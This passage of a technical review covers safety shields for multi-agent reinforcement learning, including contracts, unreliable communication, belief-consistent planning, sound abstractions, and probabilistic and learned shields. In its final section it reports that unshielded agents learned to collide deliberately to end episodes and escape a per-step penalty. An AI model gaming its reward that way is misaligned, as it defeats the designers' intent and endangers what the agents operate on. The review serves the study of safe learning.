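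The comparison somewhat favours contracts, because shields that guard against everything are the most cautious kind. Adalat and colleagues did not compare their method with shields that split a centralised shield among the agents, which also let one agent give way to another. Extra promises may also have contributed less than the results suggest. The search certified 390 of 4,097 contracts in a foraging task and 22 of 12,001 in a version of the car example, but in each environment at most two of the contracts it kept required more than the original safety rule. In the warehouse none did, so the benefit there must have come from computing the agents' permissions together.

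### What each agent has to observe

The shields for the cars and the chemical tanks use only what each agent already observes, and they store no history. This is possible because Brorholt and colleagues compute each shield in a model that contains only its agent's variables. An agent can therefore promise only what it can check using those variables.

Contract shields may need much more information, because Adalat and colleagues define policies on the full state, and the permissions Rⁱ can depend on every part of the combined state, including the monitors of other agents' promises. When agents act separately, Adalat and colleagues also require that each agent be able to work out its own permissions from the name of the current contract and its own observation history. It does not have to know the other agents' permissions.

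The method does not ensure that this condition holds. In the two-bit problem, where the agents must choose opposite actions if both bits are 1 and the same action otherwise, every state has a safe joint action. The check would therefore certify a contract that only requires the agents to be safe. But if each agent's rule depends on only one bit, no pair of rules is always safe, so at least one agent could not work out its permissions. In the experiments, the agents received enough additional information to work out their permissions, so the results do not show how well contracts work for agents with only their own partial view.

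An agent can keep some promises without observing anything. In the example where agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, agent 2 cannot tell the states apart, but it can promise always to choose a₀. Similarly, a holder that cannot see the runner can keep its promise by never leaving the plate. A promise is harder to keep when the agent has to know when it ends. In the routing puzzle, one agent must keep off another's route until the other has reached its target. If the first agent cannot see when that happens, it would have to stay off the route permanently, which may block its own way. A designer could also require an agent's permissions to be the same in all states it cannot tell apart, as the SAT method does, and reject any contract for which this is impossible.

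Another option is to tell the agents what they cannot see. In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026), an agent learns through communication when a teammate completes a step relevant to it, such as opening a gate. The contracts require each step to succeed within a time limit with a given probability, so they do not guarantee that a bad state never occurs.

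## Communication and coordinated planning when beliefs differ

Communication removes much of the difficulty described so far, because an agent can learn from others what it cannot see itself. Some of that difficulty returns when the link is unreliable and messages may not arrive.

### Messages that may not arrive

In the coordinated attack problem, two generals win a battle only if they attack at the same moment, and a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. Suppose general A sends the message "attack at dawn" and the messenger gets through. A doesn't know this, so A will not risk attacking. B can work that out, so B will not attack either. B could send a confirmation, but then B would not know whether it had arrived.

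Fagin and colleagues credit Yemini and Cohen with the proof that no number of confirmations is enough. In outline, suppose that some set of rules does lead to a joint attack, and consider the case with the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last delivered message hears nothing afterwards, so this general would have the same information if the enemy had captured that messenger, and would still attack. The other general would also have to attack, because the rules never let one attack alone. The generals would then attack after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that the original number was the smallest. The contradiction would not arise if the generals attacked without any messages, but the problem rules that out.

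Robots that must lift a tray together are in the same position, since actions that agents must take together require common knowledge. Without any messages, they could still lift at a time step agreed in advance. But if only robot 1 can see whether the space above the tray is clear, and every message may get lost, they can never safely lift it. Repeating the message reduces the risk without removing it. If robot 1 sends six copies before lifting, and each is lost independently with probability 0.1, robot 2 misses all six with probability one in a million.

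This holds for every safety task. If the link might lose every message, any guarantee of safety must hold even when it does. In that case each agent acts on its local history alone, so the same rules would keep the team safe with no link. An unreliable link therefore can't guarantee safety for a team that couldn't guarantee it without the link. For example, sending one bit solves the two-bit problem only if the bit is certain to arrive.

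Even unreliable messages can allow agents to do more. Suppose cell 3 of the corridor belongs to A, and B is in cell 4 and sees nobody. A sends the message "I will stay out of cell 3 in step 7" and keeps this promise whether or not the message arrives, so it needs no confirmation. If B receives the message in time, it may enter cell 3 in step 7. Otherwise B stays where it is, so the only effect of a lost message is that B stops unnecessarily.

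The message has to name the step, because B might otherwise act on it too late. Fagin and colleagues show that if every message arrives within a second, but at an uncertain moment, common knowledge never arises. A must wait a second to be sure that B has the message, and each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another second. The same is true if the limit is a nanosecond. But if the agents share a clock and the message states when A sent it, its contents are common knowledge as soon as the second is over. Two robots with a shared clock and a guaranteed limit on delays can therefore lift the tray together.

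If the robots only have to lift within a second of each other, robot 1 can send the message and lift immediately, and robot 2 can lift when the message arrives. Even this looser coordination is impossible if messages may get lost.

### Different data, different plans

Agents can plan while they act instead of following a fixed convention. Each agent uses its own data to find the best joint action, then carries out its part. This works if the agents share all their data, but it can fail badly if they don't.

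In the tiger problem, suppose that agent 1 has heard "left" and agent 2 has heard "right", and each believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the side it heard. For each agent, the expected reward if both open the opposite door is 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5 points, compared with −2 for listening. Agent 1 therefore decides that both should open the right door, and agent 2 decides that both should open the left one. They open different doors, a joint action that neither planned and both would have rejected, and lose 100 points.

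Kundu, Rafaeli Shimron and colleagues (2024), in *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing*, call robots action-consistent if they all select the same joint action, whatever their beliefs. Their algorithm for two robots, VerifyAC, lets a robot check this without sending anything:

1. The robot finds the best joint action, a, for its own belief.
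2. It lists every sequence of observations its partner might have made since they last shared data. It works out the belief the partner would have in each case and checks that a is still the best choice.
3. It does the same for every sequence of observations that, as far as the partner knows, the robot itself might have made.

In the second step, the robot checks that its partner will select action a. In the third, it checks that the partner can be equally sure that the robot will select a. If all the checks succeed, the robots act without communicating.

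If the checks fail, the EnforceAC algorithm has the robots share observations and try again. A robot whose third step fails sends some of its own data. A robot whose second step fails does not need to request data, because its partner runs the same check as the partner's third step and will send the data unprompted. The process always ends, at the latest when the robots have shared all their observations.

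In the tiger problem, agent 1's second step fails because a partner that heard "right" would prefer the other door. If the sounds are only 65% reliable, opening a door after one sound is worth 0.65 × 20 − 0.35 × 50 = −4.5 points, so each agent prefers to listen again whatever it has heard. All the checks succeed, and the agents don't need to communicate.

This test is strict because it fails if even one unlikely observation would change either robot's choice. A relaxed version adds up the probabilities of the observations that favour each joint action. The robot acts without sending anything if, in both the second and third steps, the total for its choice is the highest or exceeds a given threshold. Both robots calculate these totals from their shared history, so they get the same figures. If the threshold is at least one half, only one joint action can pass, so the robots cannot act on different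 ones, though they sometimes will if the threshold is lower.

Kundu and colleagues assume that the robots know each other's models and past actions, and that messages arrive instantly and without errors. The amount of computation also grows quickly, because the number of possible observation sequences is exponential in the number of steps since the robots last shared everything.

Tests of the method used two simulated robots searching a grid for disaster victims. Each robot observed only its own cell, and its sensor was wrong 25% of the time. The team's reward increased as uncertainty about the victims' locations fell. The table gives averages for 200-step runs in which every cell was initially equally likely to be empty or occupied. Full sharing takes 400 messages per run, one in each direction per step. In the last column, the link between the robots was down for 30 steps that they could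 not predict.

| Method | Steps with different choices | Messages | Computing time in seconds | Steps with different choices, link down for 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| share everything | 0 | 400 | 1.2 | 21 |
| share nothing | 179 | 0 | 1.3 | 179 |
| strict test | 0 | 238 | 17.8 | 16 |
| relaxed test, threshold 0.7 | 0 | 215 | 23.1 | 21 |
| relaxed test, threshold 0.3 | 0 | 213 | 87.7 | 21 |

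Kundu and colleagues say the strict test saves 40–60% of messages, but in their three scenarios with a working link it saved between 37.5% and 40.5%. That is still a large reduction, and the robots never disagreed in those scenarios. Computing time rises as the robots communicate less, because each has more possible observations to consider. If the test fails while the link is down, the robots have no remedy, and they chose different joint actions in about half of the steps where this happened.

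A second experiment used camera data from two real robots mapping an indoor space. Over 30 runs, robots that shared nothing disagreed in 38% of planning sessions. Robots using a threshold of 0.8 still disagreed in 24%, although they sent 82% as much data as robots that shared everything. An exact calculation would rule out disagreement at this threshold, but camera observations are continuous, so the robots could sample only a few of the possibilities. This presumably explains why they still disagreed.

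### The best action given all the data

Two agents' observations together might change the decision even if neither agent's would alone. Suppose both agents in the 65% version of the tiger problem have heard "left". If they pooled their observations, their belief would be 0.775, and opening the right door together would be worth about 4 points. Without pooling, they agree to listen and lose 2 points. The two robots looking for a fire made the same kind of mistake when they agreed to swap places.

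Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman's algorithm looks for the joint action that would be best given both agents' data. An agent goes through everything its partner might have observed, adds each possibility to its own data, and finds the best joint action for each combination. This gives each joint action a probability of being the best one. The agent selects the joint action most likely to be best if that probability exceeds a threshold, and otherwise communicates.

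An agent that has heard "left" assigns a probability of 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545 to its partner having heard the same. So there is a 0.545 probability that opening the right door is the best joint action, and a 0.455 probability that listening is. At a threshold of 0.7, the agent would communicate.

Next, the agent estimates how likely its partner is to agree. For each set of observations the partner might have made, it works out what the partner would select under the same rule. It then adds up the probabilities of the sets for which the two agents' selections match.

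Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman multiply the probability that a joint action is best by the probability that the partner selects it to get the probability that both agents select the best joint action. This is correct only if the two events are independent, and they usually are not, because both depend on the same unseen data. For example, at a threshold of 0.5, an agent that has heard "left" would select the right door. This is the best choice with probability 0.545, and the partner selects it with probability 0.545. The product is about 0.3, but both events occur exactly when the partner heard "left", so the true probability is 0.545. In other problems the product can be too high. If the two probabilities are p and q, the agent can be sure only that the joint probability is at least p + q − 1, which is 0.8 when both are 0.9. When both are 1, the product and this lower bound both equal 1.

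Finally, the agent estimates how much performance it loses without its partner's data. It calculates the expected reward of the selected joint action from its own data, and again with each set of data its partner might have. If the average difference, as a share of the expected reward, exceeds a limit δ, the agents share data even if they already agree on what to do. This makes sense in search tasks, where the reward depends on how much the agents know.

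In simulations on a four-by-four grid with fires in the middle, each agent started with two observations it had not shared, and the agents planned four times. The results are averages over 75 runs:

| Method | Sessions with different choices | Communication | Return, judged on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| share everything | 0% | 100% | −7.44 |
| share nothing | 50% | 0% | −7.57 |
| relaxed test of Kundu and colleagues | 25% | 12.5% | −7.55 |
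| new algorithm, δ = 0.1 | 25% | 12.5% | −7.45 |
| new algorithm, δ = 0.05 | 25% | 62.5% | −7.42 |

The new algorithm does about as well as full sharing with an eighth of the communication, though the differences in return are small compared with the variation between runs (about 0.4). All three selective-communication methods used a threshold of only 0.2, and their agents ended up with different choices in a quarter of the sessions. Lowering δ increased communication fivefold but didn't change how often the choices differed, because the extra messages are meant to improve what the agents know rather than to make them agree.

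### Agreeing on an unsafe action

Both algorithms maximise expected reward, so the agents may agree on a dangerous action. Suppose two robots can cross a bridge with two supports. The bridge collapses under them only if both supports are damaged, and each is independently damaged with probability 0.01. Each robot can inspect one support. The team gains 10 points if both robots cross, gains nothing if they wait, and loses 500 if the bridge collapses.

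A robot that finds its support intact wants both to cross. A robot that finds its support damaged calculates an expected score of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9 points for crossing, so it also wants both to cross. Every observation by either robot leads to the same joint action, so the strict test succeeds and the robots cross without communicating. If both supports are damaged, both robots still choose to cross and the bridge collapses. They would have known that the collapse was certain if they had shared their observations.

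A larger penalty would change the decision here, but the robots will still accept some risk under any finite penalty. A shield would instead keep each robot off the bridge unless its own support was intact. This is safe without any messages, but a message can make it less restrictive, since a robot with a damaged support may cross if its partner reports that the other support is intact.

Agreement guarantees safety if at least one agent knows the joint action is safe and the other agent does its part. But the agents must be certain to agree, so a 90% chance of agreement is not enough.

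When local shields satisfy the product condition, agents do not need to agree to stay safe, because even the combinations of actions that nobody planned are safe. Disagreement then lowers the team's reward, and the planning algorithms can be used to reduce that loss.

### Shields that merge when agents meet

Agents that are far apart seldom need to know much about each other. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) uses this to make centralised shields practical for larger teams. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states it can reach in the next k steps. At every step, the algorithm groups agents that are close together and merges their shields into one, which checks the group's joint action and replaces it if it is unsafe. When the agents move apart, the shield splits again.

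This avoids a weakness of factored shields, where an agent often has to wait at the border between two regions because neither shield has information about the other side. On maps with four agents, both kinds of shield prevented all collisions during learning, and agents with dynamic shields needed fewer steps to reach their targets. In a continuous environment with twelve agents, dynamic shields prevented all collisions, while agents whose only protection was a collision penalty in their reward averaged 38 collisions in one task.

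The shields have to check enough steps ahead. If the two trams leave their signals together, they cannot avoid colliding three steps later, but a shield with k = 2 would still let them leave. For the same reason, agents with momentum have to merge their shields while they can still avoid each other.

Xiao and colleagues assume that all agents observe the joint state, so their experiments do not test whether merging shields only when necessary saves messages. When agents observe different things, they could apply the same idea to communication by exchanging positions and intended actions only with agents near enough to be dangerous. They would first need some way to detect each other, such as a short-range radio signal. The disadvantage is that safety then depends on the communication link exactly when the agents are close together.

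### When the link fails

Xiao and colleagues do not consider what happens if the communication link fails as two agents approach each other. If their shields cannot merge, each can check only its own agent. For example, if two robots are on either side of an empty cell, a shield that ignores the other robot would let its own robot enter, and the two could collide. If each shield instead accounts for every move the other robot might make, it would keep its own robot out. The team is then as cautious as it was with factored shields, but safe as long as the robots can stay where they are.

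The link can also fail just after the merged shield has made a decision. If the shield tells robot 1 to go and robot 2 to wait, and only robot 1 gets the message, robot 2 may go as well. The designer can prevent this by giving each agent i a fallback action fᵢ, such as staying, for when no message arrives. The merged shield should then approve a joint action a in state s only if

{a₁, f₁} × … × {aₙ, fₙ} ⊆ Safe(s)

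This is the product condition again, with two actions for each agent, so the resulting combination is safe whichever agents receive the message. The condition forbids some useful joint actions. For example, robot 1 cannot move into a cell that robot 2 is about to leave, because robot 2 will stay there if it does not get the message. The link may also stay down, so the agents must be able to remain safe from the next state onward using only their own observations.

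In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss*, Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos (2026) divide the robots into four groups, each with a coordinator that always knows its own robots' positions. When messages between groups are lost, a neural network predicts the positions of the other groups' robots. A safety filter then looks for moves that keep its own group out of every cell those robots could reach by any move. If it finds none within its search limit, the whole group waits.

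Sun and colleagues prove that moves which pass the filter cause no collision between groups in the next step if the positions are correct. Their proof doesn't cover the fallback, which is to wait. Waiting is also safe if the positions are correct and every group checks its moves against all the others, because the groups then stay out of any cell where a waiting robot might be. When a message is lost, the guarantee depends on the network's prediction. In tests with 40 to 100 robots and 20% of messages lost, there were no collisions, and the filter changed fewer than 8% of the moves. Sun and colleagues also measured how many robots reached their goals when 40% or 60% of messages were lost, but they report collision rates only for 20%.

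A filter could keep its guarantee by considering every cell a robot might occupy, rather than a single predicted cell. In open space, a robot that moves at most one cell per step could be in any of 5 cells after one step without a message, 13 after two and 25 after three. In a crowded warehouse, a few lost messages in a row would probably stop every robot.

Delays cause similar problems for vehicles that move continuously. Their designers often use control barrier functions, which are at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A filter limits the vehicle's controls so that the function can't fall below zero. With several vehicles, the function usually depends on where the others are now, and designers may assume that this information is current. *FORMULA* (2026), a method for robots that move in formation, assumes a fixed network without delays. *Time-Invariant Control Barrier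 Functions for Bounded STL Safety* (2026) reports that, with random delays of 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, a standard filter meant to keep agents at least 1 metre apart let the average minimum distance fall to about 0.78 metres.

In *Local Safety Filters for Networked Systems via Two-Time-Scale Design*, Dall'Anese (2026) replaces coordination between the parts of a network with local estimates of some of the missing information. The paper bounds how far the system can stray from the path it would follow under an ideal centralised filter. A designer could use such a bound to choose a safety margin.

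Extra distance does not always help, though. *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm* (2026) simulates drones that take turns broadcasting their positions on one radio channel, so each drone's information about the others is slightly out of date. In the simulations, the delay hardly affected the drones' choice of route, which depends only on the crowd's average position, but it did cause collisions. A wider safety margin made collisions more frequent in a bottleneck. Each drone can instead use its neighbours' last few broadcasts to predict where they are now. This helped only when the delay was long enough to be dangerous, because at shorter delays prediction errors caused additional collisions.

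## What a shield's guarantee depends on

When agents can't rely on a communication link, their local shields may be all that prevents an accident. A decentralised shield that satisfies the product condition guarantees that the agents never reach a bad state and that each agent always has a permitted action. This guarantee holds during and after training, whatever the agents have learned and however chance events turn out.

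However, Melcer and colleagues prove this guarantee only for the model the designer uses to compute the shield. It also holds in the real environment if the model covers everything that can happen there, the sensors work as modelled, every agent uses its part of the same shield, and the designer has marked every unacceptable state as bad.

### Sound abstractions

The model is usually much simpler than the environment. For driverless cars, Melcer and colleagues suggest a model that tracks the relative positions of cars, pedestrians and obstacles but leaves out the passengers' temperature controls. Let σ(s) be the model state that stands for the real state s. The model is a sound abstraction if it meets four conditions:

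- **Transitions:** if joint action a can lead from s to s′ in reality, it can lead from σ(s) to σ(s′) in the model.
- **Initial states:** if the environment can start in s, the model can start in σ(s).
- **Observations:** if agent i can observe o in s, the model lists o, or a simplified version of it, among agent i's possible observations in σ(s).
- **Bad states:** if s is bad, σ(s) is bad.

A sound model must include everything that can happen, though it may also include things that never do. So every real sequence of events has a counterpart in the model, with the same actions and matching observations. If the real agents could reach a bad state while obeying their shields, the agents in the model could too, but the shields rule that out.

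A single transition missing from the model can break the guarantee. In the tram example, a shield computed for dry rails lets one tram leave its signal one step behind the other. If wet rails then delay the tram in front by a step, the two can arrive at the crossing at the same time.

A wrong starting state can do the same. The corridor convention always lets each agent move away from the other, and assumes A is on the left. Suppose someone puts the robots back the wrong way round after a repair, with A in cell 4 and B in cell 2. A moves left, B moves right, and they collide in cell 3. This mistake is detectable, because in the model A can never be in cell 4 without seeing B in cell 5. A shield could raise an alarm whenever its agent's observation fits no state in the model.

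A designer can get a sound model of a small environment just by discarding the rewards and the exact probabilities. Large environments require more judgement, and Melcer and colleagues call abstraction "an art". For example, if robots move continuously and the model divides the floor into cells, one movement may or may not take a robot into the next cell, so the model has to include both outcomes.

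### When the model is too coarse

Merging states makes a model smaller but adds transitions, and too many added transitions can mean that no shield exists. Suppose the designer of the tram model merges the three distances from the crossing into one state, "approaching". A tram in this state might be waiting at its signal or already one step from the crossing. In the model, both trams could therefore be on the crossing in the next step, whatever they do. The algorithm then marks the starting state as unsafe, although the real trams could easily avoid each other.

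If the designer merges only the two distances at which a tram is rolling, a shield exists again. But a tram then has to wait at its signal until the other tram has reached the crossing, whereas the full dry-rail model lets it follow one step behind.

Melcer and colleagues give a similar example with distances between agents. One state can stand for all distances of at least 10 units, because the agents cannot get closer than 8 units in the next step. If one state instead stands for all distances of at least 2 units, the agents might always be about to collide, and the method may find no shield.

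The model also has to include whatever makes the agents' observations agree. Suppose two robots at a junction see the same light, and its color determines which one may go. If the model leaves out the light's color and lists both colors as possible observations for each robot, it includes cases where each robot sees its own go color. The shield would still be safe, but it could not use the light to let the robots take turns.

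### Sensors that make mistakes

A sensor error gives an agent an observation that the model leaves out. Suppose A is in cell 2 of the corridor and B is in cell 3, which belongs to A. If A's sensor misses B, A's shield permits A to enter cell 3, and the agents collide if B stays there.

The designer can restore the guarantee by adding "sees nobody" to A's possible observations in state (2,3). But if either agent's sensor might miss the other in any cell, shields based on the current observation alone would allow the agents only to stay or retreat, because the next cell towards the other agent might always be occupied.

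*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield for a single agent that estimates the state with a learned component. The shield uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single estimate with a set of estimates that contains the truth with a chosen probability. It permits an action only if the action is acceptable for every estimate in the set. The agent can take more actions than if the shield guarded against every conceivable error, but the guarantee is only probabilistic.

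### Bad states that nobody listed

A shield does not prevent accidents that are missing from its list of bad states. For simplicity, Yang and Yoshida count a collision only if two agents are in the same cell after a move. Two robots in neighbouring cells could therefore swap places without violating the requirement, although real robots would collide. To forbid this, the designer could add the robots' previous positions to the state and mark every swap as bad.

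An incomplete list is easy to overlook, because the shield will still pass every check against that list. Melcer and colleagues warn that users could become overconfident, since the model, the safety requirement or the program that computes the shield may contain errors. They recommend redundant safety systems wherever an accident would be serious.

### Safety without progress

Even with a perfect list of bad states, a shield that only avoids them doesn't ensure that the robots reach their destinations, because two robots can avoid every bad state by waiting forever. A designer can also require the shield to keep the agent out of dead ends, from which it can't reach its target, but the model then has to be more accurate. Carr and colleagues prove for a single agent that if the shield only has to avoid bad states, its guarantee still holds when the model includes transitions that can't occur.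 If the shield also has to keep the target reachable, their guarantee requires the model to contain exactly the transitions that can occur.

Suppose a one-way door leads into a yard, and the model includes a transition in which the yard's exit gate opens. The shield lets the agent in because, in the model, the agent could leave through the gate. If the gate is permanently locked, the agent will be safe in the yard but never reach its target. Even with a correct model, the shield guarantees that the agent will eventually arrive but doesn't limit how many steps it takes.

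Nor does safety imply good performance. In the Flashlight environment, for instance, agents with local shields often earned much less than agents without any.

### Agents outside the scheme

All the agents have to follow the same shield, because mismatched shields can cause collisions, just as mismatched conventions can in the corridor. Shields computed from the same model can still differ. In their experiments, Melcer and colleagues deliberately randomised the splitting step so that different runs would produce different shields. A designer therefore has to install the shield from a single run on every agent, and any update has to reach all of them before they continue.

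This is impossible for pedestrians or another company's vehicles. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policies for Factored Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, treat such an outsider as an adversary who may do anything the model allows. The outsider's choice then becomes one more thing that can go wrong, like a gust of wind. If W is the set of states from which the agent can stay safe against this adversary, the shield permits action a in state s only if

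Post(s, (a, b)) ⊆ W for every action b open to the outsider

The 2021 method separates the parts of the state that matter for safety from those that matter only for reward. It computes all the choices that are safe against the opponent, then searches them for the policy with the highest reward. The agent must observe everything that matters for safety, but it may be uncertain about the rest. The researchers tested the method in simulations of drones and driverless cars, and on a physical robot with limited energy.

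Treating an outsider as an adversary can rule out many useful actions. Suppose both trams are waiting at their signals. The table shows when tram 1 may leave.

| What tram 1 can assume about tram 2 | Dry rails | Rails that may be wet |
|---|---|---|
| It has a matching shield and gives way | at once | at once |
| It might do anything | once tram 2 has left its signal | once tram 2 has cleared the crossing |

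If tram 2 stays at its signal all day, tram 1 has to wait all day too. If both companies treat each other's trams as adversaries, neither tram will ever leave. If tram 1 cannot see tram 2, it can never leave, because at any moment tram 2 might be about to leave.

In the corridor, A would have no safe action at all if B might do anything.

*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) instead models the other agents as random, with behaviour the designer might learn from data. Its shield keeps the controlled agent's risk within a chosen threshold of the lowest achievable risk. If tram 2 leaves its signal in only 1% of steps, tram 1 can go at once with a 1% risk of a collision. Whether that risk is acceptable is a matter of judgement. The estimate also depends on the data, and a new timetable could make it badly wrong.

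### How small risks add up

A shield based on possible-state sets treats a state with a probability of one in a billion like any other possible state. Whether such a small risk is negligible depends on how often the agents take it. If a sensor fails once in a billion steps and each robot takes one step per second, a single robot would have a failure about every 32 years, but a fleet of 1,000 would have one about every 12 days.

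Larger risks add up much faster. If each step carries an independent risk p of an accident, the probability of at least one accident in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Limiting the risk of each action can still leave a high risk over the whole task. If each step has an independent 0.001 probability of a safety violation, the probability of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the total below 1% over those steps, the risk per step would have to be no more than about one in 100,000.

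### Probabilistic shields

A probabilistic shield permits some risky actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) uses probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely events are in a model, to measure the risks during learning. In a common version, let Q(s, a) be the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a bad state if the agent takes action a now, and let V(s) be the lowest such probability over all actions. The shield permits a if

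δ · Q(s, a) ≤ V(s)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. At δ = 1, the shield permits only the safest actions, and smaller values permit more. If V(s) is 0, however, the shield permits only actions with no risk at all, whatever positive value δ has. This version therefore allows more than an ordinary shield only where the agent cannot be perfectly safe.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the shields Jansen and colleagues published in 2020 have no formal guarantee and may violate safety in practice. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show why with a small example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. Yang and Yoshida are therefore too generous when they credit probabilistic shields with explicit probability guarantees.

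Suppose the agent in this example is a robot that must cross an icy bridge, where it falls with probability 0.1 whatever it does. On the way there, it twice chooses between a safe road and a shortcut on which it also falls with probability 0.1. Its total risk is 0.1 with no shortcut, 0.19 with one and 0.271 with both. With a limit of 0.2, the robot may take one shortcut. At each choice, the shortcut raises the risk from that point on from 0.1 to 0.19. Because the increase is the same at both choices, a shield that considers only the current state either permits both shortcuts and breaks the limit, or forbids both and is stricter than necessary.

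A shield that remembers earlier choices would solve this problem, but Heck and colleagues prove that memory isn't always enough. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms. Each room has a button that is certain to cause an accident, and the limit on the total risk is 0.5. An agent that would press the button in only one of the rooms has a risk of 0.5, which is within the limit. An agent that would press it whichever room it enters has a risk of 1.

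The shield can observe what the agent does in one room, but not what it would have done in the other. If the shield permits both buttons, some agents will exceed the limit, and if it forbids either one, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit. So no shield can keep every agent within the limit without interfering with some that already are. The theorem holds for any limit strictly between 0 and 1. The designer has to decide in advance which room gets the allowance.

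Heck and colleagues also developed shields that guarantee a limit on the total risk. One of them starts by permitting only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds choices that the agent tried to make, provided that the worst combination of everything it permits stays within the limit. It has to wait until the episode ends because, if it added choices during the episode, it would permit the button in whichever room the agent was in, and the risk would again be 1. These shields permitted significantly more than the other safe shields in the experiments, but they can require a large record of histories.

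### Probabilities in a team

Heck and colleagues consider a single agent that sees the state. If several agents see different things, each would have to estimate the risk from its own belief, and that belief depends on the other agents' policies. These policies change as the agents learn, so an estimate that was correct earlier may become too low.

Yang and Yoshida's approach of checking a finished shield with the program PRISM avoids this problem, because it does not require the agents' policies. Such a check calculates the highest possible risk r(s) for each state. It sets r(s) to 1 for bad states and 0 for all others, and then updates the other states repeatedly until the values settle:

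r(s) = max Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) r(s′), over all permitted joint actions a

Here s must also include the agents' latest observations and whatever their shields have stored. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lowest possible risk.

The highest risk is more useful for safety, since no permitted behaviour has a higher one. The lowest risk can be lower than the agents can achieve, because it is calculated as if one controller saw the full state and chose every agent's action. In the two-bit problem without a shield, the lowest risk would be 0, although two agents that each see one bit fail at least a quarter of the time.

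Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, test a softer kind of shield that makes risky actions less likely instead of forbidding them. The designer writes rules from which a program estimates P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. The shield then changes the agent's policy π to

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

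where P(safe | s) is the average safety of the agent's original choices. Suppose an agent is equally likely to take an action that is 90% safe and one that is 50% safe. Its average safety is 70%. The shield raises this to about 76%, but the agent still takes the riskier action 36% of the time. Chatterji and Acar prove that each agent's policy becomes at least as safe on average, as judged by its own shield. They do not guarantee that any particular step is safe.

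"Safe" here can mean following any rule, including a rule to cooperate. In one of their games, two agents on a grid can collect plants for a small reward or hunt a stag together for a large one, and an agent that hunts alone is penalised. Unshielded agents averaged 0.09 stags and 5.5 penalties per episode. With a strong shield in favour of cooperation, they caught 77 stags and their reward rose from 14 to 387, but their penalties for hunting alone doubled to 11.

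In groups of five, the number of stags rose with the number of shielded agents. The effect was strongest when all the agents shared one neural network, because the unshielded agents then also learned from the shielded ones' experience. An outsider with its own software would not benefit in this way.

### Shields learned from experience

All the shields described so far require someone to write a model or a set of rules. In 2025, Melcer and colleagues trained shields without either. Their agents see the full state and find out that a joint action was unsafe only after taking it.

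Each agent i has a neural network that gives every action a safety score Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) between 0 and 1, and its shield permits actions that score above 0.5. To train these networks, the method combines them into one score for the joint action:

F(s, a) = max(D(s, a), minᵢ Fᵢ(s, aᵢ))

D is another network, which the agents don't need when they act. Training pushes F towards 1 for joint actions that turned out to be safe and towards 0 for those that did not. F is never lower than the smallest individual score, so when F is close to 0 for an unsafe joint action, at least one agent has a low score for its part, and that agent's shield forbids it.

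At the junction, F must be close to 0 when both robots go, so one robot's score for "go" has to be low. But that robot can safely go while the other waits, so F should then be 1. D supplies the high score this requires. Without D, the formula could not represent that three of the four joint actions are safe.

The method also divides each agent's scores by that agent's highest score, so every agent always has at least one action that scores 1 and is therefore permitted.

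Because the shields and the agents' policies learn at the same time, an agent could make one action 10²⁰⁰ times as likely as the next most likely one before the shield found that action unsafe. The resulting correction was large enough to cause numerical errors. Melcer and colleagues solved this by limiting how far apart the actions' probabilities could get.

The experiments used a grid where two agents had to reach their goals, and two kitchen layouts from the cooking game *Overcooked*. Over ten training runs in each environment, the average number of unsafe actions per episode fell to zero with learned shields. On the grid, unshielded agents first learned to collide on purpose, because a collision ended the episode and stopped the small penalty for each step. Shielded agents could not collide, and soon learned to reach their goals instead. In the kitchens, unshielded agents were still colliding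 late in training, and agents with a large collision penalty learned nothing useful. Shielded agents earned almost as much reward as unshielded ones.

These results are good, but they show a reduction in violations and don't guarantee safety. The agents had to collide before the shield could learn to prevent collisions. The proof that the shields are safe also applies only where F has learned the right value, which nobody can check for every state in a large environment. A run of tests without accidents is weaker evidence than it may seem. A shield that failed in 3 of every 1,000 episodes on average would still have a 5% chance of completing 1,000 independent episodes without a failure.

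The method also assumes that every state has a safe joint action. This fails in the tram example. When both trams leave their signals together, nothing bad happens in that step, so the shield learns that leaving together is safe. Two steps later, neither tram can stop and they collide. Melcer and colleagues suggest also training the shield to avoid actions that lead to states with no safe joint action, but leave this to future work.

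They are not confident that adding memory to the networks would be enough to extend the method to agents that see different things. The two-bit problem shows one danger. A model-based search would report that no safe shield exists, but a learned shield would still permit an action after every observation, because its scores always include a 1, and the agents would sometimes fail.

The case for learned shields is strongest when a designer has no usable model and would otherwise rely on penalties. In these experiments, learned shields prevented more violations than penalties did and led to higher rewards. Agents can train in a simulator, where collisions do no harm. Melcer and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that even an incorrect model can be useful if the aim is only to reduce the number of violations.

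The argument against a learned shield is that it is least reliable in situations that were rare in training, and gives no warning when it is wrong. Training in a simulator does not solve this, because the simulator may differ from the real environment in ways that affect safety. If users see no accidents for a long time, they may also remove other safeguards.

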